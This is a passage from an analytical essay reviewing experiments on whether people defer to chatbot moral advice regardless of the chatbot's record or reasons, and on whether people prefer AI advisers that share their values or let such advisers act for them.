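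The second study comes close to the experiment missing from the research on puzzles, in which people see an adviser's record before deciding whether to follow it. The 490 participants first answered a dilemma and then asked a chatbot for advice on other problems. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give half of them useless advice. It told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this version very poorly. Everyone then saw sensible advice on the original dilemma and answered it again.

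The chatbot's bad record made no detectable difference to its influence. Selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option whether the chatbot's earlier answers had been useful or absurd. Altruistic advice moved people 6 points the other way after useful answers and 11 after absurd ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This would be alarming if people were deferring to the chatbot, because they would be doing so regardless of how reliable it had been. But they may instead have been judging the reasons in its final answer, and the quality of those reasons doesn't depend on its earlier answers.

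The third study was designed to separate these explanations. All 663 participants used the good version of the chatbot, which then recommended the selfish option. One group saw the recommendation with sensible reasons. Another saw it followed only by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third saw it with ridiculous reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for $200.

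The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. The averages imply a shift of about 10 points when sensible reasons were added. The difference was not statistically significant, but sensible reasons may still have a small effect. Ridiculous reasons moved people 7 points away from the selfish option. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. Krügel and colleagues also reported that adding a justification made no difference to the effect of ChatGPT's advice on a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others.

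Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer one response at a time, following a recommendation if nothing in it looks obviously wrong. The results fit this conclusion, but the experiment can't fully establish it. The dilemma already contained the main reason for the selfish choice, the extra $100. A bare recommendation may have led people to give that reason more weight, and the sensible advice may have added little they hadn't already thought of. A better test would use reasons that most participants wouldn't think of on their own.

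Even on the researchers' reading, people did not surrender their judgment completely. Across the two groups that saw either sensible reasons or no reasons, the average answer moved only from 25 to 17, on a scale where zero is the midpoint and positive numbers are altruistic. People seem to have given the recommendation some weight, as they should on the total evidence view, but the second study suggests that this weight didn't depend on the chatbot's record. Many also said that the AI had not affected their answers, so the claimant can't rely on her own impression that she has listened to the system's moral advice without being swayed.

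### Choosing an adviser that shares one's values

Someone who wants her choices to remain her own might look for an AI system that reasons from her values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people choose advisers this way. In its November study, 121 people in the US and UK completed a 21-item questionnaire about their values. They then read eight dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers, and for each dilemma chose the adviser they would ask about a similar decision.

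In one dilemma, a burned-out employee must choose between attending a close friend's 30th birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. A participant who valued caring for friends above achievement received roughly the replies below. The last column gives each adviser's share of choices across all participants and dilemmas.

| What the adviser matched | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
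|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and values | Go to the party | Your friend needs you there | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows that you can perform under pressure | 29% |
| Values only | Stay at home | A depleted friend can't be warm or present | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an adviser that starts from what they care about and offers an alternative. If so, people want something to think about and not just approval, which would ease the worry about surrendering their judgment. But the recommendations alone could also explain the results. Two of the three advisers recommended the option that the questionnaire predicted participants would choose, and together they received 60 percent of the choices. If participants ignored the advisers' reasons and disagreed with the prediction 40 percent of the time, they would have chosen the third adviser 40 percent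 of the time and split the rest about evenly, which is very nearly what happened. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may not match what participants would actually decide. People also showed no detectable preference for reasons that matched their values when the recommendation was the same.

Participants then considered using the advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology, donating to charity or screening job candidates. This time they could refuse all three advisers. They did so in 12 percent of choices about whom to consult and, in the same situations, 38 percent of choices about whom to let act for them. They refused 27 percent of the time when the adviser would only draft a message for them to edit, but those choices involved different situations. Those who did choose an adviser no longer preferred the one that shared only their values.

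People apparently see a difference between hearing advice and handing over a decision, as the independence condition requires. Still, in 62 percent of the choices, they were willing to let an adviser act for them without having seen how it would handle the task. Their answers had no real consequences, so they may be more careful with an actual apology. The people with the strongest value preferences refused drafting help 41 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those with the weakest. They may have cared more about finding their own words, or doubted that any of the three advisers would say what they meant.
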